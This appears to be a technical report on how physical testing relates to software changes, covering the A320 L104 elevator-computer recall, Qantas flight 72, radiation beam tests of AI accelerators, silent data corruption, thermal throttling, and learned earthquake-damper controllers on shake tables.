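Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data" that the flight controls need. The statement describes what could happen, though many readers took it to mean that a solar storm had caused the dive. There was no storm that day. In *Expert comment*, the radiation researchers Ryden and Dyer (2025) found the reference to intense radiation "somewhat puzzling", because the aircraft would have experienced only normal levels for its altitude. *Struck by a cosmic ray* reported that Dyer suggested a cosmic ray as the cause instead.

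The main evidence that a particle of any kind was involved is Airbus's process of elimination. According to SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, an article from a Belgian solar research centre, Airbus used a simulator connected to real aircraft computers and hydraulic parts, and ruled out every explanation it considered except an upset. This is reasonable evidence, but Airbus could only rule out explanations it had thought of, and an unsuspected software defect unrelated to radiation would not have been among them.

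A flipped bit usually leaves no physical damage for investigators to find later, so the best direct evidence would be a record in the computer itself. In the mailing-list discussion *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, an engineer described a system that counted its corrected data errors in permanent memory. The ELAC's manufacturer, Thales, examined JetBlue's two units with NTSB investigators present, but nobody has published such a record from either unit.

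Investigators and regulators have been more cautious than Airbus. According to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, the NTSB released its preliminary text on 29 January 2026. The text mentions a concern with the design of the ELAC software as a possible contributing factor and does not mention radiation. EASA's July directive still calls an ELAC malfunction a "possible contributing factor". No final report had appeared by early October 2026.

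Twelve days after the dive, on 11 November, the Sun did produce a strong radiation storm. Radiation at cruising altitude briefly rose to almost ten times its normal level, according to Ryden and Dyer's model. L104 had not yet been recalled, and ESA knew of no major effects on aviation. This is only weak evidence that L104 was safe, because the extra exposure was small. One hour at ten times the normal level adds as much exposure as nine ordinary flight hours, which an airliner can easily accumulate in a day.

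A solar storm is therefore very unlikely to have caused the dive, and a cosmic ray is a plausible but unconfirmed cause. The evidence that L104 contributed is somewhat stronger, since Airbus and two regulators acted on it at great expense, but it rests largely on an analysis that Airbus has not published. The rest of this section explains how a particle and L104 together could have caused the dive.

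### From a flipped bit to an elevator movement

Suppose a computer stores the elevator angle as a whole number of hundredths of a degree, so that 100 means 1.00°. In binary, 100 is 00000000 01100100. If a particle flips the last bit, the number becomes 101, or 1.01°, a change too small to notice. If it flips the bit worth 1,024, the number becomes 1,124, and the computer commands 11.24°.

Several checks should catch this before the elevator moves much.

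A computer can detect a single flipped bit in memory by storing a parity bit, which records whether the number of ones is odd or even, but it can't tell which bit flipped. A Hamming code adds enough extra bits to locate a single flip and reverse it. A program can also keep three copies of an important value. If they contain 100, 1,124 and 100, the program uses the majority value, 100, and corrects the second copy. According to the engineer in the mailing-list discussion, guidance accompanying the aviation software standard suggests all three methods.

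The elevator computer compares the commands that its two processors calculate from the same readings, and it gives up control if they differ by more than a set amount for longer than a set time. If these limits are too strict, harmless differences in timing will shut down healthy computers, but loosening them too much will let a wrong command reach the elevator before the backup takes over.

Plausibility limits reject commands that make no sense in flight. A limit of 5° would stop the 11.24° command. But if the particle had flipped the bit worth 256, the command would have been 3.56°, which is within the limit.

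The effect of an error also depends on how long it lasts. If the program recalculates a value every 20 milliseconds, a flipped bit disappears at the next calculation, and a heavy elevator barely moves in that time. If the program sets a value before take-off and only reads it afterwards, the error can last for the rest of the flight. The UK's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) therefore recommends that software rewrite the processor's settings often, even if they should not have changed. It also recommends repeating a failed self-test before acting on the result, and checking that memory addresses are within range before using them.

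Most of these checks are software, and they determine whether a physical disturbance has a physical effect.

### How new software can weaken the protection

After the recall, engineers on the mailing list wondered how changing only the software could affect a computer's response to radiation. Ladkin (2025) thought software could clearly make a computer more resilient, but he was less sure how new software could make it more susceptible, except by removing code that had protected the previous version.

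Removing code is the most obvious way, but a programmer can also weaken the protection without deleting anything:

- A new function may use new data for which nobody added a second and third copy.
- A new function may need larger or faster elevator movements, so the developers widen the plausibility limits, and more wrong commands fall inside them.
- Extra calculations may leave less time for checks. Ariane 5's designers left three variables unprotected partly for this reason.
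- The program may start to use a memory area or circuit that the previous version left idle, and that has weaker protection.
- On some chips, software sets the supply voltage, and a lower voltage generally makes bits easier to flip. In this case the software changes the hardware's own sensitivity.

There is no public information on which of these, if any, applied to L104. SCSC could only guess, and found it surprising that an upset had followed so soon after the release. The new version may have been meant to protect against loss of control in flight. One participant in the mailing-list discussion pointed to a FlightGlobal article that linked the recall to such an update, but warned that the article might be partly misleading. Airbus's name for the L104 modification includes the words "safety beyond standard". A function that prevents loss of control may well need authority to push the nose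 down firmly. If so, a bit flip that falsely triggered it would do more harm than a bit flip in a program without that function, even if bits flipped no more often than before.

### Separating the upset rate from its consequences

A simple formula separates the two contributions:

rate of dangerous commands = rate of upsets × share of upsets that lead to a dangerous command

The rate of upsets depends mainly on the chip and the radiation around it. Engineers can measure this rate in a particle beam, as the next section describes. The software largely determines what share of the upsets leads to a dangerous command.

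SIDC cites an estimate of about 60 errors per hour per gigabyte of memory at the peak of the November storm. If the normal rate is a tenth of that, a computer with one megabyte of similar memory has 0.006 errors per hour, or about one every 167 hours. The table uses this figure and invented shares for two software versions. It assumes that each of 6,000 aircraft flies ten hours a day with one such computer in control.

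| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Upsets per hour | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Share leading to a dangerous command | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Dangerous commands per hour | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Average time between dangerous commands in the fleet | 76 years | 9 months |

The upset rate measured with the old software would still be correct, but a safety estimate based on it would now be wrong by a factor of 100. To update that estimate, engineers have to estimate the new share of upsets that produce dangerous commands. They can do this without a particle beam by deliberately flipping bits while the new program runs and counting the dangerous commands, a method called fault injection.

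If only 1 in 10 million random bit flips causes a dangerous command, engineers using fault injection would need around 10 million flips to observe one such command. So they usually have to concentrate on the data that seem most critical, and may overlook the variable whose corruption is dangerous. They also need a realistic simulation of the aircraft, because a wrong command that lasts 20 milliseconds may be harmless in cruise but dangerous just above the runway.

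For the same reason, flying experience is a weak substitute. SCSC took the recall as a sign that upsets are fairly common and that most aviation software handles them well. Years of flying with L103+ support that view for L103+, but they are little evidence of how a version with different checks would behave, just as Ariane 4's record was little evidence of how the software would behave on Ariane 5's trajectory.

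### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 operating as Qantas flight 72 pitched down violently over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. Ryden and Dyer called the JetBlue event "uncannily similar". The Qantas case is a useful comparison because investigators explained the software's part in detail, although they never found what started the fault.

The A330 has three air data inertial reference units, which measure values including speed, altitude and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). The wing stalls if this angle is too large. One of the units began sending brief, wildly wrong values, called spikes. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), whose conclusion SIDC quotes, attributed the dive to this fault combined with a design limitation in the flight control software.

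The investigators had the unit tested extensively, including under heat, vibration and electromagnetic interference, but the tests did not reproduce the spikes. The ATSB considered a software bug, a hardware fault and various kinds of interference, and judged each unlikely. It had too little evidence to decide whether a particle had struck a chip.

The flight control computers were designed to tolerate spikes. When one angle of attack reading jumped away from the others, they ignored it and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. A single short spike was over by then and did no harm. But if a second spike was present when the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers treated it as valid and averaged it with a good reading. If the true angle was 2° and the spike was 50°, the average was 26°, which indicated a severe stall, so the computers pushed the nose down.

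Airbus could correct this algorithm without knowing what had caused the spikes. Engineers could also have found the weakness without any physical test, by simulating pairs of spikes. A test with only single spikes would always miss it. Suppose each spike lasts 0.1 seconds and the second begins at a random time within ten seconds of the first. About 1% of the pairs then have a second spike at the critical moment, so the chance of finding the weakness is about 63% with 100 pairs and above 99.9% with 1,000. Running 1,000 pairs takes less than three hours.

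Neither event's trigger has been confirmed, so the evidence doesn't fully support SIDC's contrast between internal faults on the Qantas flight and external radiation on the JetBlue flight. After both events, Airbus changed how the software responds to bad data. This was quicker than redesigning the hardware, and on the A330 it also protects against spikes from other causes.

### When the weights change

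A learned controller may receive new weights every few months, or even every week. After each update, its manufacturer has to know which evidence from physical testing still applies.

Some protections work equally well for old and new weights because they do not depend on the weights' values. The weights stay constant during a flight, so the computer can regularly check them against a stored checksum, a short number calculated from all of them, and reload them if they do not match. Triple copies and Hamming codes also work for any values.

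Other protections, such as the network's tolerance of errors, can weaken even if the number of weights and the program around them stay the same. If a particle changes one intermediate result, the other results may outweigh it, so that the command hardly changes. After retraining, the command may depend heavily on that one result. The new weights may then turn more upsets into wrong commands, even if they score better on every ordinary test.

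Plausibility limits are another example. Engineers may have set them just outside the range of commands that the old network produced. If the new network makes larger corrections, its commands will exceed the limits in normal operation, and engineers will be under pressure to widen them. The improvement in control would then remove some of the protection against upsets.

A network can also respond badly to a corrupted sensor reading, as the Qantas computers did. Those computers had an explicit rule with a 1.2-second delay, which investigators could read and correct. A network that uses several past readings can learn a similar rule during training without anyone writing it, and the next training run may produce a different one. Engineers therefore have to repeat the spike tests for every set of weights, varying the length and spacing of the spikes.

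Developers can reduce this work by placing a small conventional program between the network and the elevator. The program limits how far and how fast the network can move the elevator, and hands over to a simple controller if the commands look wrong. Because the program stays the same when developers replace the weights, its fault injection results stay valid for longer, and engineers only have to check that the new network can still fly the aircraft within the fixed limits. However, limits narrow enough to stop every dangerous command may also prevent the network from making a large correction when the aircraft needs one.

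### Which changes justify a new physical test

The decision to repeat a radiation test after a software change should depend on whether the change affects something that only a physical test can measure. Repeating the test after every change would be slow, expensive and usually uninformative, because most changes do not affect how often bits flip, but never repeating it would be equally hard to defend.

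| Change | What may no longer hold | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| New weights, with the same program, memory layout and limits | The share of upsets that lead to dangerous commands | Fault injection and closed-loop tests |
| Wider limits, slower comparisons or fewer copies of data | The same share, probably by more | Fault injection concentrated on the changed checks |
| First use of a memory area or accelerator that the laboratory did not measure | The upset rate | Radiation test of the newly used circuits |
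| Different supply voltage or clock speed | The upset rate | Radiation test at the new settings |
| New chip with the same program | The upset rate and the kinds of error | Radiation test, then fault injection with those errors |

Under this approach, the change from L103+ to L104 would have required someone to examine whether the new functions had weakened a check or added unprotected data, and to flip bits in the new program, but not necessarily to run a new beam test. Whether Airbus or Thales did the review and the bit-flip tests before the release is not public.

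The table assumes that the manufacturer knows what the software change affects, which is hard to tell from a new set of weights. The manufacturer should therefore run the fault injection automatically for each new set of weights and require a physical test if the results contain a kind of failure that the simulation cannot reproduce.

It also helps to keep the previous version ready. Airlines could fix most of the A320 fleet in a weekend because L103+ already existed, had a long record and fitted the same hardware. But aircraft that went back to it lost whatever L104 had added, and EASA required changes to their flight manuals. A manufacturer that overwrites its controller's weights every week, without keeping a tested earlier set for each hardware version in service, would have to ground the fleet until it had trained and tested a new set.

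## AI chips under radiation and heat: physical tests that measure computed outputs

A laboratory can measure how often radiation makes a neural network give a wrong answer by running the network on its chip inside a particle beam. The chip processes the same inputs repeatedly, and a computer compares every output with a reference. The network must be running during this test, whereas a hospital scanner can pass a shake test with its network switched off. The results show how that particular network behaves when particles disturb its hardware, including how often an upset changes a decision. Airbus has not published that figure for the A320's elevator computer. The test does not show that the network's answers are right when its hardware is undisturbed.

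### A beam test step by step

*Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU* (Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of four Coral chips at ChipIR, a neutron beam facility in England. Each chip is a TPU (tensor processing unit), Google's type of AI accelerator, and draws at most 2 watts. Neutrons are the usual choice for testing equipment used on the ground or in aircraft, because cosmic rays produce them in the atmosphere. The chips ran vision transformers, networks that cut a picture into patches and calculate how the patches relate to each other. The networks assigned each picture to one of 100 classes.

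A small computer outside the beam controlled each chip. It loaded the network, the test pictures and a reference output for each picture, meaning the scores the network produces on fault-free hardware. It sent the pictures to the chip one at a time, compared the scores with the reference, recorded any difference and started again from the first picture. Since the beam hit only the TPUs, the researchers could assume that every difference came from those chips.

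Suppose the reference scores for a picture are 80% cat and 15% dog. If a fault changes them to 76% and 18%, the network still chooses cat, and the error is "tolerable". If the scores become 30% and 60%, the network chooses dog, and the error is "critical". Both errors are silent data corruption, a wrong result that raises no error signal. In a crash, the network returns no answer. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) used a software watchdog to detect crashed programs and a hardware watchdog in case the operating system froze.

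*Single Event Effects Assessment of UltraScale+ MPSoC Systems under Atmospheric Radiation* (2023), by Agiakatsikas and colleagues, includes a neutron test of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (2026), by Memon, Graczyk and colleagues, lists the outcomes of its 5,985 runs.

| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct output | 2,964 | 49.5% |
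| Changed scores, same class | 2,886 | 48.2% |
| Wrong class | 46 | 0.8% |
| Crash | 89 | 1.5% |

Counting every changed output as a wrong decision would overstate the number of wrong decisions by a factor of 64. But a program that records only the chosen class would miss all 2,886 tolerable errors, which may be an early sign that the hardware is vulnerable.

If a controller outputs a valve position rather than a class, its developers have to decide how large a change in the output matters. If the valve should be 40% open, 41% is probably tolerable and 90% probably isn't. The developers should choose the limit before the test, based on how the plant responds, because a limit chosen afterwards can make almost any result look good.

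### From counted errors to a failure rate

The cross-section expresses how sensitive a chip is to particles, independently of how strong the beam was:

cross-section = number of errors / particles per square centimetre

If a chip makes 100 errors while 10¹¹ neutrons pass through each square centimetre, its cross-section is 100 / 10¹¹ = 10⁻⁹ square centimetres. One can think of this as the area of a target that causes an error whenever a neutron hits it. A square with this area would be about 0.3 micrometres on a side.

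Multiplying the cross-section by the natural number of neutrons gives an error rate. Engineers usually state it in FIT (failures in time), the number of failures per billion hours:

FIT = cross-section × particles per square centimetre per hour × 10⁹

At sea level, about 13 neutrons pass through each square centimetre per hour. The chip in the example therefore has an error rate of 10⁻⁹ × 13 × 10⁹ = 13 FIT, or one error in about 8,800 years.

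The beam makes this measurable in a working day. ChipIR delivers about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second, so 10¹¹ per square centimetre take about eight hours, compared with almost 900,000 years at sea level. Coelho and colleagues give their total exposure as equivalent to more than 258 billion years at the natural level in New York, but they probably meant hours. At the stated beam strength, 266 hours of exposure correspond to about 258 billion hours at the New York level, or 29 million years. *Testing the robustness of new AI technology for image processing*, an article from the beam facility ISIS, repeats the figure in years. The error rates do not depend on the total exposure figure.

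A stronger beam also makes it more likely that two neutrons will cause faults during the same calculation, which would almost never happen in nature. The 2022 fault-model experiment therefore kept the error rate below one per 1,000 program runs.

In an aircraft, the neutron flux depends on altitude and latitude. If it is 300 times as high at cruising altitude as at sea level, a round figure of the right order of magnitude, the 13 FIT become 3,900 FIT, or one error per 256,000 flight hours. A single aircraft would probably never have an error, but a fleet of 6,000, each flying ten hours a day with one such chip, would have one about every four days.

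Whether this is acceptable depends on what the errors do. In the ResNet-50 test, about 1.6% of the silent errors changed the predicted class. If the same share applied here, the rate of wrong decisions at altitude would be about 61 FIT. In *Single Event Effects Mitigation Techniques Report*, written for the US aviation regulator, Mutuel (2016) recommends that designers compare the error rate with the system's safety objectives and examine it more closely for more critical systems. EASA's *Single Event Effects (SEE) Caused by Atmospheric Radiation* (2018) offers manufacturers an analysis method for the same purpose.

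### Google's chip for orbit

Google is studying whether satellites could carry its data-centre chips and run them on solar power. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for this project of a Trillium TPU in a proton beam in California. Protons make up much of the radiation in the planned orbit. The beam's protons had an energy of 67 million electronvolts (MeV), but lost some of it passing through the casing, a heatsink and the circuit board before reaching the chip.

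The researchers expect a shielded chip in the planned orbit to absorb about 150 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation dose) per year, or 750 rad in a five-year mission. The chip's memory first showed irregularities at 2,000 rad, and everything else still worked at 15,000 rad, the highest dose they tried on a single chip. This is good evidence that the design would survive the mission.

Errors during the tests were much more common than permanent damage. The last column of the table converts the published doses to years of exposure at 150 rad per year.

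| Event | Average dose per event | Expected in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Silent data corruption | 14.4 to 20 rad, depending on the workload | 7.5 to 10 per year |
| Memory error that the chip detected but could not correct | 44 rad | 3.4 per year |
| Crash or reboot attributed to the server's memory | 400 rad | One in 2.7 years |
| Crash or reboot attributed to the server's processor | 450 rad | One in 3 years |
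| System crash, per TPU | 5,000 rad | One in 33 years |

The paper estimates about one silent error per 3 million inferences (passes of an input through the network), assuming one inference per second. It calls this rate likely acceptable for inference, which is reasonable for a chatbot or an image search, but the rate would be high for a controller. It amounts to about one silent error per 1,000 hours. If every error were dangerous, the rate would be 100 times the upper limit for SIL 1, the least demanding safety integrity level for continuous use. Most of the errors may be harmless, but the published rates do not separate harmless errors from wrong answers.

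Agüera y Arcas and colleagues do not establish how the errors would affect training. A training job on 10,000 such chips would have a silent error about every six minutes, and a wrong value can remain in the weights after the calculation that produced it ends.

### Thirty-nine wrong answers with every monitor normal

Memon and colleagues ran a smaller classifier, ResNet-20, on a chip that combines an ordinary processor with reconfigurable circuits. They exposed the chip to protons of 20 to 58 MeV while it classified ten pictures in blocks of 100 inferences. In one block, the first 61 answers were correct and the next 39 were all "bird", although none of the ten pictures showed a bird.

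Meanwhile, the program kept running and produced an answer every 23 to 24 milliseconds. The operating system logged no related fault, the voltage samples were within their usual range, and a memory test just before the block had found no errors. A watchdog that relied on these signs would have reported a healthy system. Nobody knows how long the fault would have lasted, because a scheduled reload ended the block. The next block failed to finish, so the reload may not have fixed the fault.

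Memon and colleagues count the 39 answers as one event because one corrupted state probably caused them all. That is the right way to calculate a cross-section, but for a controller the event's duration can matter more than the count. The 39 answers took about 0.9 seconds, and an elevator or a robot arm can move far in that time.

The researchers suggest regularly giving the network an input with a known answer, though they did not try this. A check every ten inferences would have detected the stuck answer within about a quarter of a second, unless the known answer was "bird".

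The test also recorded seven program interruptions. Some needed only a restart of one process, and one ended with a power cycle. These seven interruptions and the two output errors all occurred while a wide beam covered the main chip, the memory beside it and other parts of the board. None occurred with a narrower beam aimed mainly at the chip. This could mean that testing the processor alone misses many of the failures. But the team used the wide beam only after the narrow one, so accumulated damage could also explain the difference.

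Two output errors are also too few to estimate the error rate precisely. The published 95% interval for their cross-section under the wide beam runs from 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 5.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ square centimetres, so the upper limit is about 30 times the lower. With 100 errors, the counting uncertainty would be about 20% either way.

### Network, number format and protection

Coelho and colleagues found that rates of silent errors differed greatly between networks on the same type of chip. The rate for ViT-16, a standard vision transformer, was 5.31 times that for ViT-8, a smaller one. This seems to be mainly because ViT-16 has 16 attention heads, the parts that calculate relations between image patches, while ViT-8 has eight. Making each head larger had little effect. ViT-8's rate was 1.71 times that of a third network, whose patches share information with their neighbours.

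The effect of an error also depended on where it occurred. The transformer layers, which do most of the calculation, produced the most errors, but these rarely changed the predicted class. Errors in the first step, which converts the picture into patches, changed the class in about 15% of cases for ViT-8 and 20% for ViT-16. This step is a small part of the work, so a designer could run it twice and compare the results with little extra computation.

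The number format limits how far a single flipped bit can move a value. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which can overwhelm everything else in the calculation. In an 8-bit format that covers the range from −1 to just under 1, flipping the highest bit turns 0.5 into −0.5. The Coral TPU uses 8-bit numbers, but its errors can still matter, because −0.5 can be a badly wrong value and a program that checks for absurd results is less likely to catch it than 10³⁸.

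Protection often covers only part of the chip. Error-correcting codes, such as the Hamming codes used in aircraft computers, protect stored data. In Google's test they detected the memory errors in the table, but the silent errors came mainly from the arithmetic circuits and the small working memory next to them. *Evaluation of Xilinx Deep Learning Processing Unit under Neutron Irradiation* (2022) similarly found that the codes on a reconfigurable chip considerably protected the operating system and data handling, but the circuits that ran the network were the most vulnerable part. A data sheet that lists error-correcting memory is therefore weak evidence about the network's answers.

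### Fault injection and what it can miss

Beam time is scarce, and a beam gives engineers little information about how an error spreads inside the chip. Engineers can avoid both problems by injecting faults into a running program or a simulation of the chip's circuits, because they then know exactly which bit they changed. But it is hard to choose faults that resemble real ones. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) used more than three million simulator hours to inject faults into the logic gates of a modern graphics processor. These faults could turn results into zeros, infinities or invalid numbers. When a fault flipped bits in a result, it usually flipped more than one, so flipping one bit of a stored weight would not reproduce most of these effects.

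A beam test can supply realistic faults to inject. Coelho and colleagues recorded corrupted outputs from separate parts of a network in the beam, then inserted them into the full network. This showed that errors in the first step are the most harmful.

Nijsink, Endres Forlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons*, used the beam to set the rate of injected faults. Their network recognised handwritten digits and was of the "spiking" type, in which artificial neurons exchange short pulses. They counted 492 flipped bits in its memory after 1.18 × 10¹¹ neutrons per square centimetre:

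cross-section = 492 / (1.18 × 10¹¹) = 4.17 × 10⁻⁹ square centimetres

At sea level this would be about 54 FIT. But the network used only 10,240 of the memory's 262,144 bits, so flips in the bits it used would occur at about 2 FIT.

The researchers then flipped bits at the measured rate in long simulations, and accuracy mostly declined gradually. In the beam, accuracy dropped suddenly and sharply in two of the six longest runs, which each lasted about four hours. Nijsink and colleagues suspect that faults outside the memory they had modelled caused these drops. The simulations may have been accurate for the bits they covered, but they did not predict the most serious failures.

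The most promising result comes from simulation, where letting the network keep learning while it ran slowed the loss of accuracy and partly repaired it. This needed no extra memory, whereas keeping three copies would triple memory use. But beam time was limited and only the learning version went through the long runs, so the beam test does not show whether learning helps against sudden drops in accuracy.

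### Wrong results without a beam

Chips also produce silent errors in ordinary data centres. A manufacturing flaw or wear can make an individual chip occasionally miscalculate, perhaps only for certain numbers or at certain temperatures. According to *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026), such errors can bypass error-correcting codes and are more likely with heat, heavy workloads and large numbers of devices.

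*Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), a paper on data storage, cites an analysis in which Meta found silent data corruption on about one machine in 1,000 and expected one such event every one to two weeks in large training runs. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), which describes Meta's introduction of AMD accelerators, lists silent data corruption among the new failure modes that appeared at scale. Meta's engineers more than halved the rate of failed training runs from its peak as they resolved these problems.

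A type test is a poor way to find such chips. If one unit in 1,000 is affected, a test of four specimens has a 99.6% chance of including no affected unit. Even if the test is perfect, all four can pass while several units in a delivery of 5,000 calculate wrongly. A manufacturer has to check every unit, and check it again in service if wear can cause the fault. The check is almost the same as the beam test, comparing the outputs for known inputs with reference outputs, but it uses no particles.

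Running the same network on two chips and comparing the results would also detect most faults of this kind, since two chips are unlikely to have the same flaw. It would not detect a bad decision that the network makes on both chips.

### When heat makes an answer late

A chip that gets too hot lowers its clock speed to protect itself, which engineers call thermal throttling. Normally the network still calculates the same answer, but it takes longer. Suppose an inference takes 20 milliseconds and the controller needs the answer within 25. If the clock falls by 30% and the calculation slows in proportion:

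new time = 20 / (1 − 0.30) ≈ 29 milliseconds

The answer now arrives about 4 milliseconds too late. The clock could fall by at most 20% before the controller missed its deadline.

Inference can slow by a larger percentage than the clock does. In *Seeing at the Edge* (2026), a Raspberry Pi ran a network that captions images. Its clock began to fall from 2,400 MHz after 14 to 17 minutes, so a ten-minute test would have missed the slowdown. The clock eventually averaged about 1,930 to 2,007 MHz, a drop of 16% to 20%, while the output rate fell by about 24%. With that drop in output rate, the 20-millisecond inference would take 26 milliseconds and miss the deadline, even though the clock stayed within the 20% limit. When the same board used a separate AI accelerator, it stayed below 56 °C and did not slow down.

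The effect of a late answer depends on the surrounding program. Many controllers discard a late answer and repeat the previous command, which is harmless if it happens once. But a hot chip can make every answer late, and the controller would then repeat the same command until the chip cooled.

A heat test can be strong evidence about this kind of defect if the real network and the other programs that share its chip run at the highest permitted temperature until the chip's temperature stops rising, while someone measures every response time. *When Correct Outputs Aren't Enough* (Swami, 2026) describes a small Nvidia computer whose outputs stayed accurate while it missed deadlines because several programs were competing for the same chip. Temperature readings would not have given a warning, since heat was not the cause.

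Heat can also change the decisions themselves if the software responds to temperature. *Thermal-Headroom Routing for Efficient Robot Perception in Extreme Heat* (2026) proposes that a robot read its chip's temperature and switch to a less demanding network before throttling begins. In its partly simulated tests, the chip throttled in every hot run under programs that monitored only response times. Switching networks may keep the answers on time, but a robot at 50 °C may then use a different network from the one its developers tested at 20 °C, so they would need evidence about the decisions of both.

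### A wrong answer can match the reference

In a beam test, an output usually counts as correct if it matches the reference, which is the network's own output without radiation. If the network always mistakes a certain lorry for a bridge, the reference for that lorry is "bridge", and the test counts that answer as correct. The reference also includes any differences caused by the chip doing arithmetic differently from the computer on which the developers checked the network.

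Someone who chooses between networks by a beam test alone may choose the one that makes more mistakes. Of the two that Coelho and colleagues compared, ViT-8 had less than a fifth of ViT-16's rate of silent errors in the beam, but its accuracy without radiation was 93%, compared with 97% for ViT-16. In a million pictures like those in the test, ViT-8 would get about 70,000 wrong and ViT-16 about 30,000.

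At ground level, ordinary mistakes also far outnumber those caused by particles. A chip with 13 FIT that classifies 50 pictures per second would have one radiation error in about 14 trillion pictures. Protection against radiation can still be worthwhile, especially at altitude or in orbit, because a particle can corrupt the classification of a picture that the network would otherwise classify easily, and an accuracy test would never reveal that.

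Most of these experiments also lack feedback, because a classifier's answer does not change the next picture. In an aircraft or a robot, the controller might correct a brief error after the next sensor reading or make it worse. To find out which, engineers have to insert errors into a closed-loop simulation of the vehicle, at the rate and in the form recorded in the beam test.

### Whether a result carries over to the next network

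The final error rates of two networks on the same chip can differ by a factor of five, so the rate measured in a beam test does not carry over when a manufacturer replaces the network. A manufacturer that quotes the old rate for the new network is making a claim without evidence.

Some measurements remain useful when a network gets new weights but keeps the same design. The number of calculations and the use of memory do not change, so crashes should occur about as often as before. The upset rate also still holds. As with new flight software, engineers can use fault injection to estimate the new share of upsets that lead to a wrong decision. *Cross-Layer Reliability Evaluation and Efficient Hardening of Large Vision Transformers Models* uses this approach, combining more than 70 hours in a neutron beam with more than 600 hours of simulated faults for 12 networks on two types of graphics processor.

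The sudden drops that Nijsink and colleagues observed are a good reason not to rely on fault injection indefinitely. If the injected faults omit an important failure, tests of every later network will miss it too. A new beam test makes the most sense when the network's structure changes.

Whether a manufacturer can rely on fault injection for a new network also depends on how far the old network's rate was below what the machine can tolerate. Among the six networks that Coelho and colleagues tested, the highest rate was about nine times the lowest. Suppose a machine can tolerate 100 FIT and its old network had 5. A ninefold increase would bring the rate to 45, so the manufacturer could probably rely on fault injection. If the old network had 13 FIT, the same increase would bring the rate to 117, and the manufacturer should book more beam time.

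## Learned earthquake dampers on a shake table: when shaking is the software's input

Some buildings have a damper that a controller adjusts during an earthquake to reduce sway. If the controller is a neural network, a shake table is a good way to test it, because the table's motion produces the sensor readings that the network responds to. The network's commands move the damper, which changes how the building sways, and the sensors measure the result. The software is therefore tested in a closed loop, unlike in the Californian certification test, where the shaking provides no input to a network that analyses scans.

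In the most detailed recent tests, learned controllers performed about as well as conventional ones or better. But those tests used small metal frames and a single earthquake record, so they are weak evidence of how the controllers would perform in a real building during a different earthquake.

### How a damper reduces sway

*Enhancing reinforcement learning by a finite reward response filter* (2020) distinguishes passive, active, semi-active and hybrid systems. Passive systems, such as flexible bearings under a building, work without a controller. Active systems use electricity to push on the building with a force of adjustable size and direction. Semi-active systems adjust a device's properties, such as how strongly it resists movement, and need so little power that they can run on batteries, which is useful because earthquakes often cut mains power. Hybrid systems combine several types.

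A common active system is a heavy cart on rails at the top of the building. When a motor accelerates the cart to the left, the reaction pushes the building to the right. If this force opposes the building's velocity, it removes energy from the sway. A badly timed force adds energy, so an active damper with bad software can make the building sway more. A semi-active device mostly resists movement, so a wrong command usually does less harm.

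### A network trained on the table

Zhang (2026) trained a network on a shake table for a Hong Kong doctoral thesis, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Empowered Active Vibration Control Strategies*. The table shook an aluminium frame half a metre tall, with one floor and a motorised cart on top. Sensors measured the cart's position and the accelerations of the floor and the table. The network had only two layers of four artificial neurons and set the motor's voltage 500 times per second.

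An untrained network might drive the cart into the ends of its track, so Zhang first let a simple formula control the cart during 400 seconds of random shaking and trained the network to imitate it. Zhang then improved the network on the table itself with reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Each trial had 30 seconds of random shaking and 10 seconds without shaking. The reward was higher when the floor accelerated less, the cart moved less and the motor used less voltage. After 110 trials, or about 73 minutes, the floor's peak acceleration had fallen from 0.96 g to 0.59 g.

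Every trial used the same 30 seconds of shaking, so the improvement could have been specific to that recording. Zhang then tested the finished network on a different random recording, a slow sweep from 0.5 to 3 Hz, and a scaled version of the El Centro record, a widely used recording of a 1940 earthquake in California. Zhang compared the network with a conventional linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) controller, which calculates its commands from a mathematical model of the structure. The table includes a few values calculated from the published percentages.

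| Test | No control | LQG controller | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random shaking, peak displacement of the floor | 6.5 cm | 3.5 cm | 2.5 cm |
| El Centro, peak displacement of the floor | 7.9 cm | 6.1 cm | 5.4 cm |
| Frequency sweep, peak acceleration of the floor | 1.05 g | 0.16 g | 0.16 g |

These results are strong evidence about the software. If the network had learned to push at the wrong moments, the frame would have swayed more, and the sensors would have recorded it. The network also did well on an earthquake record after training only on random shaking.

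### What the comparison on three storeys shows

Zhang repeated the experiment with a three-storey steel frame, about one metre tall, and trained two networks. One received eight values, the displacement and velocity of the cart and of each floor. The other received only the four values for the cart and the top floor.

In the El Centro test, the network, which received eight values, reduced the roof's peak displacement by 64%, while the LQG controller, which received only four, reduced it by 40%. A conventional controller that used all eight values came much closer to the network's performance. Zhang measured drift, how far one floor moves relative to the next, as a share of the roof's displacement without control. The peak drift was 0.20 with the network and 0.22 with the conventional controller, and the peak floor accelerations were almost equal. When the network and the LQG controller both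 used four values, the network had a clearer advantage, with a peak drift of 0.21 against 0.29, but the network's peak voltage was 56% higher.

The thesis also overstates the reduction in peak drift under random shaking, which it reports as 74%. That figure compares the drift of one storey with the displacement of the roof, to which all three storeys contribute. When such a frame sways in its slowest pattern without control, the bottom storey accounts for about 44% of the roof's displacement, so the network's ratio of 0.26 probably represents a reduction of about 40%.

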